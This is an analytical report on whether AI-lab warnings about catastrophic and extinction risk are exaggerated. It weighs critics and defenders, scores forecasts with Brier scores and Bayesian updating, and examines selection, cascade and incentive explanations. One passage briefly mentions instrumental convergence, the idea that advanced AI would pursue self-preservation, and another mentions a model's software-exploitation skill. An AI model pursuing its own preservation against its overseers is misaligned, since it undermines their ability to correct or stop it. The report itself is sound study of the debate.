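# The Accuracy and Effects of AI Risk Warnings from San Francisco Labs

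## What the charge of exaggeration claims and how it can be tested

AI risk warnings are public statements that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm, from lost jobs and automated hacking to human extinction. Many of the best-known warnings come from people at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, especially OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Critics say these people exaggerate how dangerous AI is and how soon the danger will come, and that the news media spread the exaggeration. Defenders reply that the warnings are sincere and that many have been accurate or too mild. The dispute grew much louder in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

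### The four claims

The charge of exaggeration joins four claims:

1. Lab staff overestimate the risk. Their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is too high.
2. Lab staff expect the danger too soon. Their timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a stated ability or cause a stated harm, are too short.
3. The media amplify both errors.
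4. The resulting alarm damages public trust and policy. Economists would call this a second-order effect, a consequence of the warning itself and not of the harm it describes.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Engineers might be right about the pace of progress but wrong about where it leads. Newspapers might sensationalize an accurate warning, or legislators might respond to it with a bad law. The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test the claim about timelines by comparing old forecasts with what happened, and the claim about amplification by comparing news stories with what the quoted people said.

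A warning is exaggerated if it describes a risk as more likely, more severe or nearer than the evidence available at the time supported. A warning that doesn't come true was not necessarily exaggerated. For example, a doctor who gives a lump a 10% chance of being cancer has not exaggerated just because the biopsy comes back clean. People can also exaggerate in good faith, so commercial motives and criti-hype (criticism that accepts and spreads a technology maker's inflated claims) are separate matters from accuracy.

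### The critics' case and the reply

The best-known name for the practice is "doom trolling", which Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, used in *Dear AI Companies* in June 2026. He was responding to an Anthropic report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Newport imagined Ford warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. He argued that if the labs believe their products may cause mass harm, they must stop work and press every rival to stop, and that if they do not believe it, they are frightening millions of people for money.

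The dilemma is about the labs' conduct and doesn't show how large the risk is, because a company can behave badly and still describe its product correctly. One of Newport's readers cited the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew of a grave risk in their business and concealed it. Newport has also moved toward the view that the labs mean what they say. In September 2026, he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that conversations with people connected to the labs had persuaded him that futurist conviction drives much of the labs' behaviour. He argues in the same essay that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that enlarging today's language models will not produce it. He therefore thinks the warnings overstate the risk, but he agrees that the labs are dangerous and expects them to cause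 "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Philip Ball, a British science writer, challenges the authority of the people who give the warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator on AI, and that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he added that journalists had hardly examined where the extinction claims came from because they assumed that the makers of a technology know it best. He thinks the labs should be answered by challenging their framing, not with "numbers or probabilities". But his claim that most predictions have been wrong is itself numerical, and checking it requires listing the predictions with their deadlines and counting how many failed.

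Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the labs, accepted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon, after about three years at the two companies, could testify to what people there think. Marcus wrote that some of Coxon's other statements were speculative or outside his expertise, and that the media too rarely separate the two kinds of statement.

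The critics disagree about how alarm causes harm. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a think-tank paper, warns of over-regulation, arguing that news coverage feeds panic about extinction, which leads lawmakers to adopt stringent rules. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom* that exaggerated fears "cause real harm". The linguist Emily Bender has nearly the opposite worry. In remarks collected in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she described the labs' warnings as a way to draw attention from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, which she says AI companies are already causing. Ng and Bender could therefore disagree about whether the same policy was harmful or overdue.

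The main reply is that dismissing the warnings can also be a mistake. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that AI researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s, long before anyone was selling chatbots. Ng himself says in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. Sincerity rules out the theory that the fear is a sales pitch, but the fear could still be wrong.

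In a stronger form of the reply, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public does and have early training data on future models months in advance, so they often warn about progress that nobody else can see yet. This early access gives some extra weight to their short-range warnings, but much less to claims about the 2030s. Outsiders can also check the short-range warnings, since the model usually comes out and they can then test it.

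Automatic skepticism may also be distorting the news. In an interview summarized by Zershaaneh Qureshi, a journalist said that when she writes about AI capabilities, her editors almost always ask whether the claim is just marketing. She thinks this question is becoming a bias of its own. If she is right about newsrooms in general, the media play down some warnings while amplifying others, and only a study of coverage could show which effect is larger.

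### San Francisco as a place and as a label

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, while Google DeepMind, the third leading lab, has its headquarters in London. Meta is in Menlo Park, about thirty miles south of San Francisco, and Microsoft is near Seattle. Two of the most prominent people to warn of extinction, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, built their academic careers in Toronto and Montreal.

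Critics nonetheless use "San Francisco" to mean a professional community whose members move between the same employers, as Coxon did, and share expectations about where AI is going. In the PBS interview *Doom Trolling* (2026), Newport said that talk of AI as the harbinger of a "new digital end times" is prevalent in San Francisco culture, and that the labs use such language more out of custom than strategy. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, calls the outlook the "San Francisco Consensus". Futurism reported that he meant the term as a joke about beliefs held only in the city, including that superintelligence will arrive "within six years".

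When critics add up failed warnings, the label "San Francisco labs" can lead them to count forecasts from people outside the labs. A forecast by a Montreal professor or a Berkeley nonprofit is not evidence of how accurate OpenAI's staff are, even if all of them read the same essays. The two most famous documents in the dispute show how easily these groups are confused.

### The two statements of 2023

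The first is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all labs to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. When the letter reached the news a week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

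Few signatories of the pause letter worked at the companies in question. The Future of Life Institute's own list of prominent signatories has three DeepMind researchers among many professors, nonprofit directors and entrepreneurs. The letter also names two people who now criticize extinction warnings. Marcus signed it, and Bender is not on the list, but the first footnote cites her work as evidence that AI poses profound risks.

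Lab leaders did sign the second document, a single 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The signatories held that the world should treat reducing the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it does pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with Hinton and Bengio. No leader of Meta signed. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told him that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies.

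Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement contains a prediction that could have failed, though critics often cite both as failed prophecies because the labs did not pause and no catastrophe followed. The pause letter puts its most alarming content in questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", and gives no date by which control would be lost. The extinction statement is about how much priority the risk should get, so people with a p(doom) of 1% and people with a p(doom) of 50% could both have signed it. A reader can still call the documents alarmist or the pause a bad policy.

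### Dated predictions and the Brier score

Among warnings that make a forecast, dated predictions are the easiest to check because they name an event and a deadline. In December 2025, Eric Schmidt said that AI would be able to learn from itself within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). His prediction can be checked in December 2029 if people agree beforehand on what "learn from itself" means.

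Many warnings do not meet that condition. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) observed that a major cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and human extinction are different events, and that evidence for the first cannot establish the probability of the last. Setting a date adds further claims, because dangerous abilities might exist by 2030 without anyone deploying them, and safeguards might hold. He also noted that wording changes as warnings are repeated. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a headline that drops "could" turns that possibility into a deadline.

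Forecasters usually attach a probability to a dated prediction, and the standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (q − o)²

Here q is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of the year.

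| Forecast | Score if the system passes | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25 every time. If the true probability is p and a forecaster states q, the average score over many such questions is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is zero only when q equals p. Inflating a 10% risk to 30% adds 0.04 to the average, as does playing down a 30% risk to 10%.

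The outcome of a single forecast proves little, because events with a 90% chance fail to happen one time in ten. Detecting exaggeration takes many forecasts. If a group gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance and only sixty occur, the group was overconfident, whatever its reasons were in each case.

### Conditional predictions and warnings that prevent the harm

A conditional prediction states what will happen if something else happens first, and it can be tested only when that condition is met. Anthropic made one in April 2026, when it declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The company said the model's skill at finding and exploiting software bugs could have severe consequences, and it shared the model with a few organizations so they could repair their systems. In June it released a version with added safeguards. Newport, in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom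 Trolling Needs to Stop*, offered what he called the jaded interpretation, that the April warning had been a publicity stunt. But the warning was about a public release without safeguards, which never took place, so a lack of disasters after April cannot show that it was false.

Such a warning may prevent the harm it predicts. In the familiar case of the year-2000 bug, programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Companies and governments spent years on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with little disruption. Some people remember this as a needless panic and others as a successful repair effort, and the lack of disruption is consistent with either view.

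Further evidence can distinguish a warning that prevented harm from one that exaggerated the danger. The hazard must have been real, which a laboratory can often show, for instance by letting the model attack a copy of the unrepaired software. Records should show that people acted because of the warning and that their actions would block the harm. The best evidence would be that systems whose owners ignored the warning suffered more than those whose owners heeded it. If the neglected systems did equally well, the warning probably overstated the danger. For Mythos, investigators would look at how many serious flaws the chosen organizations found and fixed, and at what happened to similar software elsewhere once equally skilled models became widely available. Without such evidence, people could excuse any failed prediction by saying that the warning prevented the harm.

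### Bare probabilities and the quiet years

The hardest warning to test is a bare probability for a single event, with no intermediate steps to check. Fortune (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Humanity's survival through the decade would not prove him wrong, because survival was the likelier outcome under his forecast, and if everyone died, no one would be left to check it.

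Sceptics sometimes appeal to history. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the base rate of human extinction, its frequency in the past, is zero, and concludes that estimates should start there. This is some reason to start with a low estimate, but not with exactly zero, because by the rules of probability no evidence could ever raise an estimate of zero. The essay concedes that the past is only mild comfort.

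A more modest argument is that the years since 2023 have been quiet, and that each quiet year should count against the people who are worried. It should, but by very little. Suppose that one person puts catastrophe at 10% a decade and another at 0.1%, and that each spreads the risk evenly over time. The worried person gives a decade without catastrophe a probability of 0.9, and so gives three such years 0.9 to the power 0.3, or about 0.969. For the unworried person the figure is 0.999 to the power 0.3, or about 0.9997. An observer who began with even odds between the two views updates by Bayes' rule, which weights each view by how well it predicted what happened:

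0.969 / (0.969 + 0.9997) ≈ 0.492

After three quiet years, the observer's estimate has fallen from 50% to about 49%. It would fall to 47% after a quiet decade and to 25% after roughly a century. Most people who give warnings also expect the risk to grow as AI improves, so the early years are even less informative.

Years without a catastrophe are evidence against extreme claims. If someone had put the chance of catastrophe at 50% a year, the probability of three safe years would have been only 12.5%, and the same observer would now give that claim about an 11% chance of being right. But safe years cannot settle a dispute between 10% and 0.1% a decade, which are roughly the estimates of Hubinger and many of his critics.

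Intermediate predictions can move the odds much faster. People who expect catastrophe usually expect other things to happen first, such as AI systems that do a programmer's work for a full day or help a novice make a weapon. Suppose the worried person gave such a milestone an 80% chance by a certain date, and the unworried person gave it 20%. An observer who started at even odds would move to 80% in favour of the worried view if the milestone arrived on time, and to 20% if it did not. That one result would be as informative as about 130 years without a catastrophe. It bears on p(doom) only to the extent that the two people's views of catastrophe depend on the milestone, since someone can predict every advance in AI correctly and still be wrong about whether those advances lead to catastrophe.

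## Theories of why labs and media might overstate or understate risk

Failed forecasts can show that a group exaggerated but not why, and the reason affects how much to discount the group's next warning. If lab staff exaggerate because warnings help their business, their private forecasts should be less alarming than their public ones. If labs attract people who already expected the danger, the two should match. Labs also face pressures to understate risks. Most of these mechanisms can operate just as easily whether the underlying belief is true or false, so finding one at a lab doesn't refute the lab's warnings.

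### Selection of believers

Selection changes the average opinion of a group by changing who belongs to it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within five years. A fifth of those 200 join a lab, but only a twentieth of the other 800 do. Each camp supplies 40 recruits, so half of the lab's staff expect AGI within five years, compared with 20% of the profession. Nobody's reasoning was distorted. In general, if a share s of researchers hold a belief, and holding it makes them r times as likely to join, then

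share of believers inside = rs / (rs + 1 − s)

With s = 0.2 and r = 4, this gives 0.8 / 1.6, or 50%.

The believers may still be right. They may have joined because they noticed early how steadily the models were improving, in which case the lab's average opinion is more accurate than the profession's. Because labs attract believers, outsiders should give less weight to the number of lab staff who agree with each other, but they have no reason to adopt the opposite view.

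The effect on p(doom) is harder to predict. People who think the work will probably kill everyone have a strong reason to stay away, or to resign as Coxon did. If a fifth of researchers are that worried and are half as likely as others to join, they make up only 11% of the staff. Recruitment into safety teams has the opposite effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take extinction seriously, which created a supply of worried recruits for the labs, universities and government. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a typical path, in which a student joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence* and later builds language models at a technology company. A lab's safety researchers may therefore be more worried than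 the profession while its product engineers are less worried, and a journalist who quotes only the safety researchers will overestimate how worried the lab's staff are.

Hearing arguments can also filter out sceptics. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how people investigate an unusual claim. They hear a first round of arguments and drop out if it doesn't persuade them. Those who stay raise objections and hear another round, and the process repeats. How persuasive each round seems depends partly on its actual strength and partly on chance. Suppose there are four rounds, and each persuades 70% of the people who hear it. Of 1,000 people who start, 343 reach the last round and 240 accept it. Believers are then a 70% majority among people who have heard the whole case, although it persuaded only 24% of those who started. Believers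 can also answer every sceptic, because each sceptic dropped out at a step that most listeners accepted, and they would feel equally secure in their position if the claim were false.

One commenter, Raemon, replied that the critics' own writing had been persuasive evidence, because over four years of reading their objections, Raemon found that they often missed the main points. That is a good reason to discount those critics. But the filter also reduces the supply of good criticism, since an engineer who finds the idea silly after one round will rarely spend years developing the best case against it. Many experts have never reached the later rounds. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation.

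The interviews with AI researchers in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* found that those who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments for AI risk. They may have learned something from the arguments, or they may have come across the arguments because they were already inclined to agree.

### Copying colleagues

People who work together can also adopt each other's beliefs. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes informational cascades, in which people with little evidence of their own accept a claim because others seem to. In the paper's example, one person signals that a waste dump is dangerous, and a second has doubts but defers to the first. A third, who would otherwise have called the idea silly, takes it seriously because two people believe it. Someone who hears about the dump later finds that all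 his friends agree, and assumes they can't all be wrong.

A simple model shows how sensible people can go wrong in this way. Suppose that a new training method is equally likely to work or fail, and that each researcher has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They announce their opinions one by one. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if her own evidence disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so the group learns nothing more. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.09, so the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is

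0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%

A hundred researchers voting by secret ballot would almost never choose the wrong answer. Kuran and Sunstein point out that a consensus produced by a cascade rests on little information, so a small shock can overturn it. They add that a cascade may stay inside one subgroup while the rest of society thinks otherwise.

In a reputational cascade, people say what they think their group approves of, whatever they privately believe. Studies of the AI safety community suggest that both kinds of cascade could happen there, though they don't show that either has. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites their study for the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and for the danger that its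 members come to think alike. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), found that researchers on AI safety and on AI ethics connect mainly with others in their own field.

The evidence about individuals is informal. For *The Seeker's Game*, a visitor to Berkeley in February 2023 formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30, most of them involved in AI safety. The resulting sketches use pseudonyms. "Fang" found it hard to ask whether effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, was harmful, because most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it. "Taurus" hid his doubts about a deal between Anthropic and Google from friends at Anthropic, partly because he might apply for a job there. "Othello" suspected that a friend's work at a lab could end civilization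 but said nothing because it would have been unbearably awkward. Fang's silence protects the movement's beliefs, and the silence of the other two spares the labs criticism. The visitor did not know how typical any of them were. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on San Francisco's AI industry, told Qureshi of many factions with different motives, which counts against a single shared creed.

### Danger as a sales pitch

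Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that spreads a maker's inflated claims. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to extinction warnings, suggesting that people warn of disaster when they have something to sell.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning that AI might end civilization also sells AI, whether or not the speaker intends it to. In his account, AI companies need enormous sums of money that only an extraordinarily powerful technology could justify. The warning describes such a technology, and anyone who believes it will easily believe that AI can handle office email. Serazio accepts that the risk may also be real.

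If he is right, labs should prefer warnings about spectacular power to warnings about ordinary defects, because a model that might outwit humanity sounds more valuable than one that leaks customers' records. But Serazio has also studied more than seventy AI commercials, and they sell convenience. The ones he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies, and their themes include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Danger might still impress investors, but the theory would then need evidence that it does.

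Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for that evidence. They reconstructed what they call the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, shifts public discussion to future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. According to the argument, these effects together distract from the harm AI does today.

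Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the money and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months before the pause letter and the extinction statement. ChatGPT could therefore have increased both fear and funding, even if fear attracted no investment. Fear could still have made a smaller contribution. Researchers could test for this by comparing how investors treated companies that warned of extinction with how they treated Meta, whose president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, publicly doubted such speculation.

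Swoboda and colleagues find little more support for the other three effects. Executives had power over policy long before anyone discussed AI extinction, and in the tobacco and energy industries they typically used it to downplay risks. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google, for example, took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening people would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since frightened voters may demand more of it. They concede that some distraction is possible, because measures against one kind of risk can compete with measures against another.

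Their examples date mostly from 2023 and 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock offerings. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Neither point weakens the argument that the fear and the boom had a common cause. The critics who say that fear drove the boom still have to show that it added to ChatGPT's effect.

### Rivalry and the date of AGI

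Competition gives labs a separate reason to announce short timelines. Investors and recruits want to back the company that will reach AGI first, so a lab that names a distant date seems to have fallen behind. Suppose every lab privately expects AGI in ten years but says five, and investors learn to double whatever they hear. A lab that honestly said ten would now sound as if it meant twenty, so every lab keeps saying five even though investors aren't fooled. Legislators and newspaper readers, who don't know to double the number, may take it literally.

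Researchers face a similar temptation. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) notes that private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and argues that people in the field have incentives to exaggerate how fast and inventive their work is while playing down safety and reliability problems. These incentives would make timelines too short and risk estimates too low, which supports the criticism that labs expect AGI too soon but weakens the criticism that they overstate the danger.

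### Reasons to keep quiet

Legal liability gives labs reasons both to publish warnings and to withhold them. If a lab writes that its model could help someone make a weapon, and someone then makes one, the victims can cite the document to show that the company foresaw the harm. But courts can also hold a manufacturer responsible for failing to warn. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer a broad statement about AI in general to a detailed one about the company's own product.

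A stock offering can also give a lab reasons both to overstate and to understate risk. Serazio sees the offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic are considering as a reason to advertise AI's power. American securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. This encourages companies to write long lists of dangers, including remote ones. But the same company would not want a new report of its model misbehaving to come out in the week of the sale.

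Public hostility to data centers gives AI labs a reason to understate risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Much of this opposition is about issues other than AI risk, such as electricity prices, which worried 77% of respondents in the same survey. Still, a company that needs building permits gains little by giving local residents another reason to object.

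A lab can gain favor with regulators and customers by warning that AI is dangerous while saying as little as possible about the model it is selling. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists regulation and reputation among companies' incentives to do safety research, since being known for safe development attracts staff and customers. Evidence that a company's own model is unsafe would damage that reputation.

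A lab has the most to lose from what it discovers about its own systems. If testers find that a new model can help plan an attack, the lab may have to delay the release, add safeguards and answer to regulators. It can avoid this by testing less thoroughly. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. In The Guardian's *The office block where AI ‘doomers’ gather to predict the apocalypse*, safety researchers in Berkeley said that excessive financial rewards and an irresponsible work culture had led some people to ignore a catastrophic risk. These accusations come from people who are already worried, just as the sales-pitch theory comes mostly from people who are not. Labs do sometimes disclose dangerous capabilities despite the pressure to stay silent,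 as Anthropic did when it publicized the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Availability cascades in the news

Most people hear about lab warnings through the news and social media, where copying can spread much further. Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade combines informational and reputational cascades with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. It usually starts with a striking event. Reports make the danger easy to recall, so more people believe in it and say so, which gives reporters more to write about. News organizations generally emphasize danger over safety because they want larger audiences. Doubters meet fewer people who share their doubts, and many stop speaking up because they would have to justify themselves at length, so others mistake their silence for agreement.

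Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978, newspaper stories and a campaign by Lois Gibbs, a local resident, turned the site into a national emergency. Two years later Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion of spending on hazardous waste over five years. The follow-up studies that Kuran and Sunstein cite found no abnormal health trends among the residents. They call campaigners like Gibbs "availability entrepreneurs" and think that many, perhaps most, believe their own warnings, partly because the people around them do.

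Advocacy groups outside the labs also campaign about AI risk. One of them, ControlAI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Critics who blame the labs for public alarm need to separate the labs' statements from these campaigns.

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein credit some campaigns with overcoming public apathy about neglected problems. They also describe the reverse, in which people stop mentioning a serious danger and then stop thinking about it. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2009) argues that the availability heuristic can push people toward action or inaction. People have no example of human extinction to recall, so the heuristic might lead them to underrate the risk unless films and headlines supply examples. Lichtenberg applied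 the theory to Coxon's resignation and concluded that the enormous reach of Coxon's post did not make its claim more credible than earlier warnings.

*Technological hype and AI in journalism* argues that news outlets can gain standing by resisting hype as well as by adopting it. Editors who routinely ask whether an AI claim is marketing may therefore be protecting both their readers and their paper's reputation.

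### Observations that would separate the mechanisms

Researchers could separate selection from copying by surveying people before a lab hires them and again two years later. If selection is the only cause, recruits will arrive with short timelines and keep them. If their timelines shorten after they arrive, they have either copied their colleagues or learned from models that outsiders can't see. Forecast scores would help distinguish these explanations, because people who have learned something should beat outsiders on questions about the following year, while people who have only copied should agree with each other without being more accurate. Researchers could also collect sealed forecasts before any discussion. If the forecasts converge afterwards and signed answers differ from anonymous ones, concern for reputation is probably part of the cause.

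The marketing and rivalry theories both imply that what labs say in public differs from what they believe in private. If a lab publicly predicted AGI in three years but planned its internal budgets around ten, that would be strong evidence for the rivalry theory. If the marketing theory is right, public warnings should intensify before a company raises money and should concentrate on impressive abilities. If labs understate risk mainly because of legal and political fears, their internal test results should be more alarming than the ones they publish, and outsiders or departing staff should often be the first to reveal problems.

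Departing staff offer an imperfect test of how working at a lab affects what people say about risk. They no longer have to promote or protect the company, but many still own shares, and those who resign in protest were probably the most worried to begin with. A fairer comparison would follow the same people before and after they leave and include those who left for ordinary reasons, such as a family move.

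The timing of news stories is a better sign than their number of whether journalists are responding to evidence. If they are, they should write more after a serious incident or a new test result, and change their tone when a finding turns out to be wrong. In a cascade, journalists write in response to other stories, and corrections have little effect. At Love Canal, a panel appointed by the state's governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings made no noticeable difference to what followed.

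## Scored forecasts of AI progress and timelines

Forecasters have made dated predictions about AI since at least 2021, and many can now be scored because their deadlines have passed. Most of these forecasters worked outside the frontier labs, but their predictions show how fast informed people expected AI to improve, which provides a baseline for judging whether a lab's timeline is short or reasonable.

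In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts across many subjects. They predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI models scored far higher than predicted. Steinhardt held a second contest in 2022. The forecasters' predictions were again too low, and AI experts' predictions were even lower.

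### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that had answers by 2025.

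One question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, so their Brier scores on the question were

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The worst possible score is 1, so both groups did badly, although the experts gave the outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same calculation for the tournament's other AI benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension test QuALITY, gives similar results.

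| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

The four failures are correlated, because a better language model tends to do better on every test. The three exam rows also make the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. Each row shows the probability they gave to a score at least as high as the one models reached, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give that only 50% on average. But the superforecasters averaged 12% on those rows and the experts 30%, so both groups still expected too little progress.

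Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters had nearly the same accuracy. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

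The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so these results don't settle who is right about p(doom). More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

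### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Respondents to a later survey had an outlook closer to that of the labs' worried staff. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through X and its newsletter to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. About 73% of the respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

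These respondents mostly did not overestimate progress on the survey's five benchmarks, which is evidence against the idea that short timelines come from a general habit of exaggeration.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
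| Cybench, hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

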